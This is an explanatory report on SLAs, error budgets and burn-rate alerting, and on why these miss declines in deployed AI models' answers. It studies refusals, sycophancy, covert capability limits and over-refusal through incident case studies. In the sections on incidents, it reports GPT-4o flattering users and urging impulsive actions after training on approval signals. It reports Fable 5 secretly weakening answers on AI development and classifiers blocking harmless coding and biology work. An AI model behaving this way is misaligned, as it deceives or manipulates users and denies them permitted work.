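# Service Level Agreements and the Safety Behaviour of Deployed AI Services

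## How service level agreements and threshold alarms work

A service level agreement (SLA) is a contract that sets measurable targets for a service and a remedy for missing them. Telephone companies have written SLAs since the late 1980s, and cloud and web providers now routinely publish them. Most targets concern uptime (the share of time or requests for which the service works) and response time. Monitoring software measures both continuously and raises an alarm when either crosses a threshold.

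Companies sell access to AI models in much the same way, but a model can stay available and fast while its answers get worse. It may begin to refuse harmless requests, get more facts wrong, or help with things its operator's rules forbid. Operators would like an alarm for these problems too, and some of their customers would presumably like a contract that covers them. Whether they can use existing kinds of agreements and alarms depends on what engineers have been able to assume about their current measurements, which are mostly timings and error codes.

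### Indicators, objectives and error budgets

Much of today's vocabulary follows the usage of Google's site reliability engineering (SRE) teams, who keep the company's production systems running. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the teams' first book, distinguishes three terms that people often lump together as "SLA". A service level indicator (SLI) is the measured quantity. A service level objective (SLO) is its target value over a stated period. An SLA contains objectives and adds consequences for missing them. If nobody has spelled out what happens when the service misses a target, Google considers that target only an objective. By this test, most "SLA violations" people talk about are missed objectives, since violating an actual agreement could lead to a court case. Google also advises teams to hold themselves to a stricter objective than the one they advertise, so that they can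 deal with problems before customers see them.

Google's *Implementing SLOs*, from the later *Site Reliability Workbook*, recommends expressing nearly every indicator as the number of good events divided by the number of all events. This ratio runs from 0% to 100%, and the same alarm software can handle every indicator in this form. The ratio also lets a team define an error budget, which is the share of bad events that the objective allows. For example, an objective of 99.9% leaves an error budget of 0.1%.

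Google gives two reasons for allowing some bad events. First, each further "nine" of reliability costs more and users notice it less. Second, new releases and patches cause more outages than anything else, so a team that allowed no failures could not update its service. The remaining budget is the amount of risk the team can still take this month, and managers can hold back a release when little is left.

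Google also distinguishes what an indicator should measure from how it is measured. For example, an engineer can use the server's log to compute the share of home page requests that load in under 100 milliseconds, but the log leaves out requests that never reached the server. A probe that loads the page in a browser will catch those, though it may miss trouble that affects only some users. Code inside the page itself comes closest to measuring what users experience, but engineers have to build and maintain it. The same definition can therefore produce three different numbers because load time is measured in different places, even though everyone agrees on what 100 milliseconds means.

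### Following every transaction

A single purchase on a website may pass through a web server, an ordering program, a database and a payment system, often on machines that belong to different organisations. Business transaction management is the practice of following each transaction across all the tiers of a system. Ed Horst, a vice president at the software vendor AmberPoint, explained the need for it in Enterprise Systems' *Q&A* (2009). He said that technical staff could see some of the steps, but transactions tended to "vanish" between them, and only the customer reliably knew that something had failed. Horst had a product to sell, but his description of the problem is reasonable.

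Horst's main requirement was to "track and record each transaction", which is difficult because the same transaction must be recognised in every component it passes through. One method attaches a unique tag to each message, but it works only if every component passes the tag on, and packaged software often does not. AmberPoint instead computed an identifying fingerprint for each message without changing the message.

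Oracle's *Working with Transactions*, the manual for a product of this type, describes how the operator names a start message and an end message. The software links the messages in between, again by fingerprints, and reports the number of transactions started and completed, the number of faults, and the average and maximum transaction times. The operator then writes an SLA policy, as described in Oracle's *Configuring and Viewing Alerts*. A policy consists of a quantity, a failure threshold, an optional warning threshold and an evaluation period. The threshold can be a fixed value, such as a fault rate above 1%, or a departure from the service's own past performance. The period can be fixed, such as a month evaluated once at the end, or rolling, such as the last ten minutes evaluated every two minutes. BMC, another vendor, offers a similar pair of levels, "warning" and "critical".

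By default, SAP's *Real User Monitoring*, for example, calculates every ten minutes what share of executions finished within 3,000 milliseconds, and sends an alert if that share is below 94%. It does so only if there were at least ten executions in the interval. A percentage based on fewer means very little.

Oracle's software counts every instance of a monitored transaction by default, but it doesn't log individual instances unless a user turns logging on. IBM's *Administrator's Guide* for a similar product warns that tracking everything in a large production environment produces vast amounts of information. These systems keep a full count but usually only a partial archive of individual cases, which does no harm for an uptime target.

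### A service with 3,000 failures to spend

A hypothetical AI assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day, and its operator wants no more than 0.1% of them to contain a policy breach, meaning a response that breaks the service's written rules. We can start with an ordinary uptime problem, where each conversation is one request that either succeeds or returns a server error, and the objective is 99.9% success. Over 30 days the assistant receives 3 million requests, so the error budget is 3,000 failures, or 100 a day.

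The burn rate is how fast the service is using up that budget: the observed error rate divided by the allowed one. At a burn rate of 1 the budget runs out exactly at the end of the 30 days. At 2 it lasts 15 days, at 10 it lasts three, and a total outage, which is a burn rate of 1,000, uses it up in 43 minutes. The share of the budget that a problem consumes is

burn rate × duration of the problem ÷ length of the period.

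Many alarm configurations use a burn rate of 14.4, the rate that uses up 2% of the monthly budget in one hour. Thirty days have 720 hours, and 2% of 720 is 14.4, so the service must be failing at 14.4 times the allowed rate. For the assistant, this is an error rate of 1.44%. At about 4,170 requests an hour, it comes to 60 failures, which is 2% of the monthly budget of 3,000.

### From a naive threshold to several windows

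Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, also from the *Workbook*, works through six designs for deciding when an alarm should go off, and rejects the first three. The aim is to notify an engineer of significant events, meaning those that consume a large part of the error budget. Google judges each design by four criteria. Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to a significant event, and recall is the share of significant events that set off an alarm. Detection time is how long the alarm takes to start, and reset time is how long it continues after somebody fixes the problem.

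The obvious design compares the error rate over the last ten minutes with the objective and alerts if the rate is 0.1% or more. It detects a total outage in 0.6 seconds and catches every threat to the budget, but its precision is very poor. Ten minutes at the threshold use only 0.02% of the monthly budget, so a service could trigger 144 alarms every day and still meet its objective. The assistant receives about 694 requests in ten minutes, so a single failure gives an error rate of 0.14%. The operator allows 100 failures a day and would get an alarm for nearly every one.

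A longer window helps with that. An average error rate of 0.1% over 36 hours uses 5% of the budget, which for the assistant is 150 failures and worth somebody's attention. A total outage still triggers the alarm in a little over two minutes. The drawback is that the alarm continues for another 36 hours after the repair, because the bad minutes stay in the average.

Google advises against a workaround for this that many monitoring systems offer, which is to keep the window short and require the error rate to stay above the threshold for, say, an hour. A total outage then triggers the alarm no sooner than the mildest one, and by the end of that hour it has used 140% of the month's budget. An intermittent fault can use up the whole budget without triggering the alarm at all. If a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten, and the alarm requires ten bad minutes in a row, each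 burst uses nearly 12% of the budget and each recovery restarts the timer. The budget runs out after nine bursts, in about an hour and a half.

The fourth design uses the burn rate directly. With a one-hour window and a threshold of 36, the alarm goes off when the service has used 5% of its budget within the hour. Precision and detection time are good, but recall is not, because a service with a steady burn rate of 35 spends its whole budget in 20.5 hours without triggering the alarm.

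The fifth design uses several thresholds because no single one will catch both sudden and gradual failures. Google suggests paging the engineer on duty, at any hour, when 2% of the error budget is used up in one hour or 5% in six hours. If 10% is used up in three days, a ticket for the next working day is enough. This closes the gap in recall, but there are more settings to maintain, and the three-day alert takes a very long time to clear.

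The sixth design, which Google recommends, deals with the clearing. It pairs each long window with a short one, about a twelfth as long, and alerts only while the burn rate exceeds the threshold in both. The long window establishes that the problem matters and the short one that it is still going on. In the one-hour rule, the alarm now stops about five minutes after the errors do. Applied to the assistant, the recommended settings look like this:

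| Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Error rate | Failures in long window | Share of 30-day budget | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 1.44% | 60 | 2% | Page |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 0.6% | 150 | 5% | Page |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 0.3% | 300 | 10% | Ticket |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 0.1% | 300 | 10% | Ticket |

If the assistant goes down completely, 60 requests fail within 52 seconds and an engineer gets a page with 42 minutes of budget left. If a faulty release instead raises the error rate from nearly zero to 0.2%, nobody gets a page. After a day and a half, the three-day window contains 300 failures and the team gets a ticket, with almost two weeks left before the budget runs out. The urgency of the alert seems about right in both cases.

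These rules don't test statistically whether a rise could be due to chance. The one-hour rule hardly needs such a test at the assistant's volume, because a service running exactly at its objective would have about four failures an hour and would almost never have 60 by chance.

Majors, Fong-Jones and Miranda (2026), in *Observability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, object that alerts built on threshold metrics give engineers no guidance on what to fix, and they would rather compute the same objectives from detailed records of individual events. Their objection concerns diagnosis, and it largely leaves intact the case for using burn rates to detect problems. Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026), in a chapter on safety engineering in *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, describe major outages in which no single component fails, which are harder for the method to handle. An AI model whose answers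 have deteriorated while every server reports success would be a similar case.

### Too few events

Everything above assumes plenty of traffic. Google gives the example of a service with the same 99.9% objective that receives ten requests an hour. Over 30 days it gets 7,200 requests, of which seven can fail without breaching the objective. One failed request makes the error rate for that hour 10%, which is a burn rate of 100 (Google's text gives 1,000, apparently by mistake, since that would be a total outage). That request uses 13.9% of the monthly error budget, and the alarm pages an engineer at once, even though single requests fail for many mundane reasons that don't justify a page.

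Google lists several remedies, and each has a drawback. The team can generate artificial requests to raise the request count, but these will cover only a small part of what real users do. If the artificial requests succeed while real ones fail, they also hide the failures. The team can pool several small services into one count, but then one service can fail entirely while the total barely changes. It can have the client software retry failed requests so that brief faults don't reach the user. It can also lengthen the window or lower the objective. Lowering the objective is easy to implement, but it changes what the service promises, so the engineers cannot decide it alone.

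The alarm arithmetic depends on how many events have been sorted into good and bad, which for server errors is all of them. If human reviewers had to do the sorting and got through 240 conversations a day, the alarm would receive only ten sorted events an hour, even for an assistant with 100,000 conversations a day.

### Why timers and error codes suit the method

First, engineers can assume that every event is counted. Prometheus' *Instrumentation*, a guide for users of a popular open-source monitoring system, recommends adding one to a counter at every failure and keeping a second counter for all attempts. The error rate is failures divided by attempts. Because nothing is sampled, there is no sampling error, and rare kinds of failure are counted as reliably as common ones, provided that the request reaches the place where the counting happens.

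Anyone who sorts the same events will also sort them the same way. A web server attaches a three-digit status code to each response. Under IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Status Code Registry*, codes that begin with 2 are successes, and codes that begin with 5 mean that the server failed to fulfil an apparently valid request. Google counts the 5xx codes as bad and everything else as good in its worked example. Consistent sorting matters most once money is involved, and Google warns that without an objective way to measure the targets in an agreement, "disagreements will arise".

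Someone still has to decide what counts as a failure. The Open Group's *Systems Management* (1998), a standard for timing transactions, has the application itself report how each transaction ended, with one code for success, one for a system breakdown and one for cases in which the system worked but produced no result. The standard's example of the last is a customer who asks for a seat on a full flight. Whether that is a failure is arguable, but a programmer decides once, in advance, and the software applies the same decision to every booking.

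A status code describes how the request was handled, not the quality of the answer. A response that breaks the assistant's policy normally arrives with code 200, "OK", like any other. Google says that correctness matters for all systems but is usually not the reliability team's responsibility. For a data pipeline, it suggests measuring correctness either by feeding in inputs whose correct outputs are known, which works to the extent that they resemble the real data, or by checking a sample of real outputs with an independent method, probably one that uses more resources. Neither method checks every real output, so neither gives a complete count of errors.

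The measurement also takes very little computing time. According to Prometheus, increasing a counter in Java takes 12 to 17 nanoseconds. Increasing two counters for each of the assistant's 100,000 daily requests would take about three milliseconds of computing time a day. The result for each request is available as soon as the request ends, which makes a five-minute window possible.

Finally, both parties can check the result. Prometheus advises monitoring on the client's side as well as the server's, because any difference between the two is informative. Contracts also rely on customers' own measurements. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), which covers a service for running AI models, an error is a request that returns a 500 code. Customers who claim a service credit (a discount on future bills) must submit their own request logs as evidence. They don't need data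 from AWS to do this, because they received the error codes themselves.

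## What AI service agreements promise, and failures they did not register

Companies that sell access to AI models also base their contracts on error codes. In their published terms as of late 2026, five large providers promise uptime and, in some cases, speed. None sets a target for refusals, factual errors or policy breaches, though large customers may have negotiated more privately.

### The published terms

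AWS last updated its agreement for Bedrock in October 2023. Microsoft (2025) covers the models it sells through Azure AI Foundry in its general *Service Level Agreement for Microsoft Online Services*. Google Cloud covers Google's models in its *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last updated in June 2026.

OpenAI makes its promises for two premium services, Fast mode and Scale Tier. Fast mode costs more per token (a word or a piece of one), and OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists what customers get for each model. Scale Tier customers buy capacity in advance, on terms set out in *Scale Tier for API Customers*. According to Anthropic's *Service tiers*, ordinary customers get "best-effort availability". Only customers who still have a contract for Priority Tier, which Anthropic no longer sells, have an uptime target.

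| Service | Uptime | Speed | Credit on the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 99.9% | None | 10%, 25% or 100% |
| Azure AI Foundry Models | 99.9% | Target speed in 99% of minutes, for reserved capacity | 10% or 25% for uptime, 10% for speed |
| Gemini API | 99.5%, or 95% for models with shorter availability | Target speed in 99% of five-minute intervals, for three Gemini 2.5 models with reserved capacity | 10%, 25% or 50% |
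| Fast mode | 99.9% | 50 to 100 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 and older, none for newer models | For missed speed targets, under some enterprise agreements |
| Claude Priority Tier | 99.5% | None | None listed |

The uptime figures are less comparable than they look. AWS divides the month into five-minute intervals, calculates the share of a customer's requests in each interval that did not return a 500 code, and averages the results. In a 30-day month, a customer qualifies for the 10% credit after about 43 minutes of complete outage, for 25% after 7.2 hours and for 100% after 36 hours. An interval in which the customer sent no requests counts as fully available, so a program that stops calling the service during an outage raises the measured uptime. AWS also excludes problems from underlying software that causes "repeated model crashes or an inoperable model", even though the service exists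 to run models.

Google is more lenient about partial failure. It counts a minute as downtime only if more than 5% of valid requests return a 5xx code, and only if there are at least five such minutes in a row. If the hypothetical assistant ran on a service that failed a steady 4% of requests all month, it would have 120,000 failures, 40 times the error budget of a 99.9% objective, yet Google would record 100% uptime. Microsoft averages the error rate over every minute of the month, so the same service would score 96% and the customer could claim a 25% service credit. Google's reliability engineers advise against using a similar duration rule for alarms.

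OpenAI measures speed by the median request in each five-minute period. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it promises more than 80 tokens per second 99% of the time. From GPT-6 on, the price list gives an uptime figure but no speed figure. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* confirms that GPT-6 Astra has no latency agreement, and adds that "eligible" enterprise contracts may provide credits when older models miss their targets. For other customers, the speed figure seems to be what Google's engineers would call an objective, because missing it has no consequence. The same goes for Anthropic's 99.5%, which doesn't cover recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

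Scale Tier comes closest to a promise about the answers. The customer buys capacity on "one specific model snapshot", a fixed version of a model, which should rule out an unannounced change of version. But this doesn't guarantee that the answers will stay as good. In both Anthropic incidents described below, the answers got worse for reasons unrelated to retraining the model.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide outputs "as is" and disclaim any warranty that they are accurate, complete or free of errors. Customers must judge whether an output suits their purpose, with human review where appropriate, and warn their own users that factual statements may be false. If the assistant ran on Claude under these terms and its operator promised a policy breach rate of 0.1%, the operator alone would be responsible for keeping that promise.

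### Microsoft's promise about spam

One commitment in these documents, on email spam, does depend on a judgement about content. In an appendix to the agreement that covers its AI models, Microsoft promises Exchange Online email customers that its filter will catch at least 99% of incoming spam, measured daily, and that legitimate business messages wrongly identified as spam will make up no more than one in 250,000 of all messages processed. Customers get a 100% credit if spam detection stays below 99% for the whole month or false positives exceed one in 100.

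Setting both limits is sensible, because a filter that blocked everything would meet the first and fail the second. Similarly, an AI model that refused every request would have no harmful compliance but a high rate of over-refusal.

Microsoft accepts financial liability for these judgements only under certain conditions. Customers must acknowledge that the classification of spam "is subjective" and accept Microsoft's good-faith estimate of the rates, based on evidence the customers supply. Both limits exclude email that is mostly not in English. The false positive limit also excludes legitimate messages that land in the junk folder, where most people would look for a filter's mistakes. Even so, a large vendor has agreed to pay for an error rate that no status code can measure, so such a contract is possible. Whether credits are an adequate remedy is a separate question that also applies to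 uptime agreements.

### Refusals with a success code

Several Claude models run behind safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and can stop a response. When a classifier stops a response, the customer receives code 200, as for any successful request, and a field giving "refusal" as the reason the response ended. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns developers that "monitoring built only on error rates won't surface" a refusal and tells them to track refusals separately. Refused requests in a batch also come back marked as succeeded.

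These refusals carry a label, but when the model itself declines, the customer gets ordinary text and has to read it to know that it is a refusal. False answers are no easier to spot. All of these responses raise the uptime percentage, and they can also help the provider meet its speed target. Google's target for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 60 tokens per second, so a long false answer delivered at 61 counts in Google's favour. A short refusal usually doesn't count either way, because Google excludes responses of 75 tokens or fewer.

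Customers can also have a refused request retried automatically on another model, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains. If the second model answers, the final response is no longer marked "refusal", though it names the model that produced it. Later messages in the same conversation may go straight to the substitute for about an hour. An operator who counts only final refusals could see none while some users spend whole conversations with a different model from the one the operator chose.

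Some safety system failures do produce error codes. On 27 February 2026, Google changed the configuration of a safety filtering service that all Gemini models depend on. The filter lost capacity and customers started getting errors. An automated alert reached engineers 17 minutes later, and they restored service in just under two hours, according to Pingoru's *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026), a copy of Google Cloud's incident report. Customers with reserved capacity received 503 codes, which count as errors under Google's current terms, but pay-as-you-go customers mostly received 429 codes, which indicate exhausted resources and do not count.

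Ordinary outages tend to surface quickly. On 7 February 2026, several Claude models began returning errors at 15:15 UTC, Anthropic posted a notice at 15:59, and the problem was over by 16:27 (Anthropic, *Elevated errors on Claude models*, 2026).

### Anthropic's three bugs in August 2025

Failures take far longer to detect when the servers keep responding. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes in unusual detail three infrastructure bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

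The bug with the best-documented reach began on 5 August, when some ordinary requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model went to servers that the company was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens, and got worse answers. At first this happened to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, the way traffic is spread over servers, increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some had many more, because once the wrong server had answered a request, follow-ups were likely to go there too.

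A different bug began on 25 August, when a faulty setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips caused the system to occasionally give a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The bug lasted until 2 September for Sonnet 4 and until 28 August for two larger models. Anthropic does not give the share of traffic it affected.

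The third bug was in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token and drawing one from the likely candidates. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find those candidates, but for certain batch sizes and configurations the compiled version returned completely wrong results and could discard the most probable token. A workaround added in December 2024 for a related fault had been hiding the problem. Engineers removed it in late August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. After that, the same prompt might work on one attempt and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour could change when debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models, but again did not report the share of traffic affected.

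Users noticed the problem first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the misrouting began. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's load balancing change. Anthropic deployed the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the first misrouted request, and finished rolling it out on its own platforms and Google's cloud on 16 September.

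An uptime alarm would presumably not have gone off, because the misrouted requests still got answers. Some of them came through Bedrock, where misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and AWS would have counted each answer as a success in its uptime figure.

The problem was large enough for an alert to catch. Suppose the assistant had suffered the same misrouting, and its operator had counted every misrouted conversation as a failure against the 99.9% objective. A rate of 0.8% is a burn rate of 8, so the six-hour rule would have paged an engineer after four and a half hours, and the monthly budget would have run out in less than four days. At 16%, the one-hour rule would have paged an engineer in about five minutes. Counting every misrouted conversation overstates the harm, since some must have received good answers, but these times are so much shorter than three weeks that they leave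 a wide margin for error.

Anthropic was measuring Claude's behaviour at the time. It ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and released changes to small groups of users first. The evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so it may still pass a test that scores the final result. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. If a score varies by a few points between runs, a fault in 0.8% of requests will not stand out.

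Privacy rules slowed the investigation. Anthropic's internal controls limit how and when engineers can look at users' conversations, especially those that users have not reported as feedback. When a server error occurs, an engineer can find the failing request in a log without reading anything private. But the evidence of these bugs was in the conversations, and engineers often couldn't examine the examples they needed to reproduce them. The delay seems reasonable given the privacy it protects, but anyone planning to monitor answers will face it in some form.

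Software could easily have counted occurrences of two of the bugs if anyone had thought of them beforehand. Whether a short request went to a long-input server is recorded, and Anthropic later reported the share to a tenth of a percent. Software can also find Thai characters in an answer to an English question without understanding either. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process, and it promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users. The compiler bug had no such easily detectable sign, and catching it would probably have required the more sensitive evaluations that the company developed afterwards.

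### Claude Code gets faster and worse

In spring 2026, Claude Code's users again complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes did not affect customers who used the models directly through the API.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort" from high to medium. This setting governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, and at high some users had waited so long that the program appeared frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits at medium effort for most tasks, which the company considered a good trade. Users disagreed, and Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting. Most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

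On 26 March, Anthropic tried to speed up sessions that users resumed after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the session restarted. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users described it as forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

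The last change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. It made the code worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

Anthropic does not say what share of traffic each of these changes affected. Each reached a different group of users on a different schedule, and together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Users reported the problems before the company's tests detected them. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems. Finding and confirming the cause of the deleted reasoning took over a week.

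A latency alarm would have been misleading in March, because two of the changes were meant to make the product faster, and by that measure the lower reasoning effort was an improvement. Uptime would not have changed. Tracking how often the program reused text it had already processed might have helped with the deleted reasoning, because each deletion also prevented that reuse. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. An ordinary dashboard would have shown the sudden fall in reuse, even if nobody looking at it would have guessed that the model had become forgetful.

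The behavioural tests failed in a different way for each change. For the change to reasoning effort, they detected a small loss, but Anthropic accepted it. The company says it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true of the model itself in this case, but the company knowingly chose a slightly less capable default setting. A threshold alarm would have gone off only if someone had decided in advance that a loss of that size was too much.

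The length limit passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing the instructions line by line, and one showed a 3% drop. A test that could detect the damage therefore existed or was easy to assemble, but nobody had run it before release.

The bug that deleted reasoning was the hardest to catch. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which automated tests seldom include, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions that engineers tried. Human and automated code reviews also missed it. When Anthropic repeated the review with a newer model, Opus 4.7, and gave it all the relevant code, the model found the bug. Checking the code change might therefore have worked better than any measurement of the answers.

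### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Both Anthropic incidents concern quality. A fault that corrupts code could in principle corrupt a refusal too, but neither postmortem mentions more harmful answers or a change in refusals. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, is the only one of the three incidents clearly about safety.

The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this raises safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. The company's published rules for the model already discouraged sycophancy.

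The cause lay in training, where OpenAI has the model write responses to a prompt, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

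OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Over the weekend it watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. OpenAI does not say in what share of conversations the model was sycophantic, but GPT-4o's users in general had the new version once the rollout was complete.

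The way the fault spread probably explains a good part of the difference between two or three days and three weeks. OpenAI had changed the whole model at a known time and was watching for the effects. Anthropic's misrouting began in 0.8% of one model's requests after a change that nobody suspected.

A timer or an error counter would not have helped, because a flattering answer arrives as quickly as a frank one. OpenAI's behavioural measurements were misleading. Its standard evaluations looked good before release, and users who got the new version in a small trial seemed to like it. An alert based on user approval would not have triggered, because approval was rising, and OpenAI had just trained the model to obtain approval, among other things.

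No evaluation in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users seeking direct help to do harm. Other evaluations, for factual errors and deception, served mainly to track progress.

Some of the expert testers who tried the model before release thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none of them named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed this vague unease against positive metrics and released the model. It later described the decision as "the wrong call", added sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations, and committed to blocking releases over qualitative concerns like these even when the metrics look good. That commitment is reasonable, but testers' impressions are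 hard to turn into an alarm with a threshold, because nobody had defined in advance what they should count.

### Changed refusals in 2026

The best-documented recent changes in refusals were deliberate. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that sent certain requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company said at launch that it had tuned the classifiers conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that on average they acted in less than 5% of sessions. If the assistant ran on Fable 5 and the classifiers acted in up to 5% of its conversations, Opus 4.8 would answer in up to 5,000 conversations a day, and the assistant's uptime would be unaffected.

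One of Fable 5's safeguards deliberately weakened its answers to requests about building advanced AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page safety document. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that researchers and developers began to protest within hours, and that the company apologised and made the restriction visible the next day. Anthropic had expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

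The critics found this by reading. For the assistant, 0.03% would be 30 conversations a day. Even if its operator could recognise every one and count it as a failure, the burn rate against a 0.1% budget would be only 0.3, too low to set off any of the standard alarms. The weakened answers would also be concentrated among people who build AI systems, so even with a small overall rate, the tool could be useless for almost everything a particular customer did with it.

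Over the next two months, visible refusals rose in coding and fell in biology. Anthropic had retrained a cybersecurity classifier before bringing Fable 5 back on 1 July after a suspension. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the retrained classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it feared that someone might use it to develop a biological weapon. On 7 August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that a rewritten classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. People could now ask about lab results and symptoms with far fewer interruptions, but professional work in virology or drug design still went to the weaker model.

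An alarm on the refusal rate might well have gone off both times, and correctly, although nothing had broken. Operators would still want to know, since a classifier that starts interrupting their programmers is a problem for them whatever the provider's reasons. But they could not tell from the rate alone whether the provider had caused the change by mistake or on purpose. Complaints are not a much better guide, because they show only that some people ran into the classifier, not how often this happens. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, for example, says that users reported a surge of blocked harmless requests after Opus 4.7 came out earlier in the year.

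Anthropic measures how often its classifiers stop harmless requests, and the results affect what customers pay. If a classifier refuses a request before the model has produced any output, Anthropic charges for the request in three categories, including biology and the development of competing AI models. It chose those categories because, as of September 2026, it measured few false positives in them. It makes no such claim about cybersecurity, where refusals at that stage are free.

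## Defining refusal, factual error and policy compliance as rates

Anthropic could choose those categories only because it had decided which requests its classifiers ought to let through. Setting an objective or an alarm for a model's behaviour requires similar decisions. Engineers can rely on status codes for most of these decisions when they count server errors, but for refusals, factual errors and policy breaches, somebody has to write down what counts as one event, which events go into the denominator, what makes an event bad, and which version of the rules applies.

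The choice of unit can change a figure several times over. The assistant's 0.1% limit applies to conversations. If each conversation had five answers, and each answer had an independent 0.1% chance of breaching policy, about 0.5% of conversations would contain a breach. Breaches probably cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but converting one rate into the other would require the data. Anthropic's figure for Fable 5's classifiers, under 5%, is per session, so developers cannot use it to work out what share of their requests the classifiers will interrupt.

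### Refusals can go wrong in both directions

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model refuses to answer. A rise might mean that the model has started refusing harmless requests, or that more people are making forbidden ones. A fall is just as ambiguous. The operator can use the rate as an indicator only by calculating it separately for requests the model should answer and requests it should refuse.

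*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) uses two rates. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of toxic prompts that get an unsafe answer. Each response receives one of three labels: refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. A response to a toxic prompt can be safe compliance, for example if it corrects the prompt's premise, so the harmful compliance rate cannot be calculated by subtracting the share of refusals from 100%.

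These rates have much smaller denominators than the assistant's breach rate. Suppose 500 of its 100,000 daily conversations contain a forbidden request, and the model fulfils 50 of them. The harmful compliance rate, which measures how well the model resists forbidden requests, is 10%, even though only 0.05% of all conversations contain a breach, which is half the limit.

Each prompt in a benchmark is labelled as harmless or not. Live requests have no labels, so the grader has to judge the request as well as the answer, and mistakes in either judgement affect the rate.

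It isn't always obvious what counts as a refusal, either. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators differed in scoring Fable 5 requests that another model answered. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, included the substitute's answers in Fable 5's scores. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, published one set of scores with the substitute's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. An operator would do best to count substitutions separately, since it can add them to the refusals later.

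### Refusals as a stand-in for safety

Software can detect many refusals from a field in the response or from stock phrases, whereas detecting harmful answers requires closer reading. Three recent studies suggest that the refusal rate is a poor proxy for safety, though the evidence is more mixed than their summaries imply.

Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on four public benchmarks. They collected over 7.1 million responses and had two of the audited models grade them. Across the audited models, over-refusal and harmful compliance had a correlation of −0.032, or practically none. Results on OR-Bench, which includes many harmless prompts that look unsafe, illustrate the range:

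| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |

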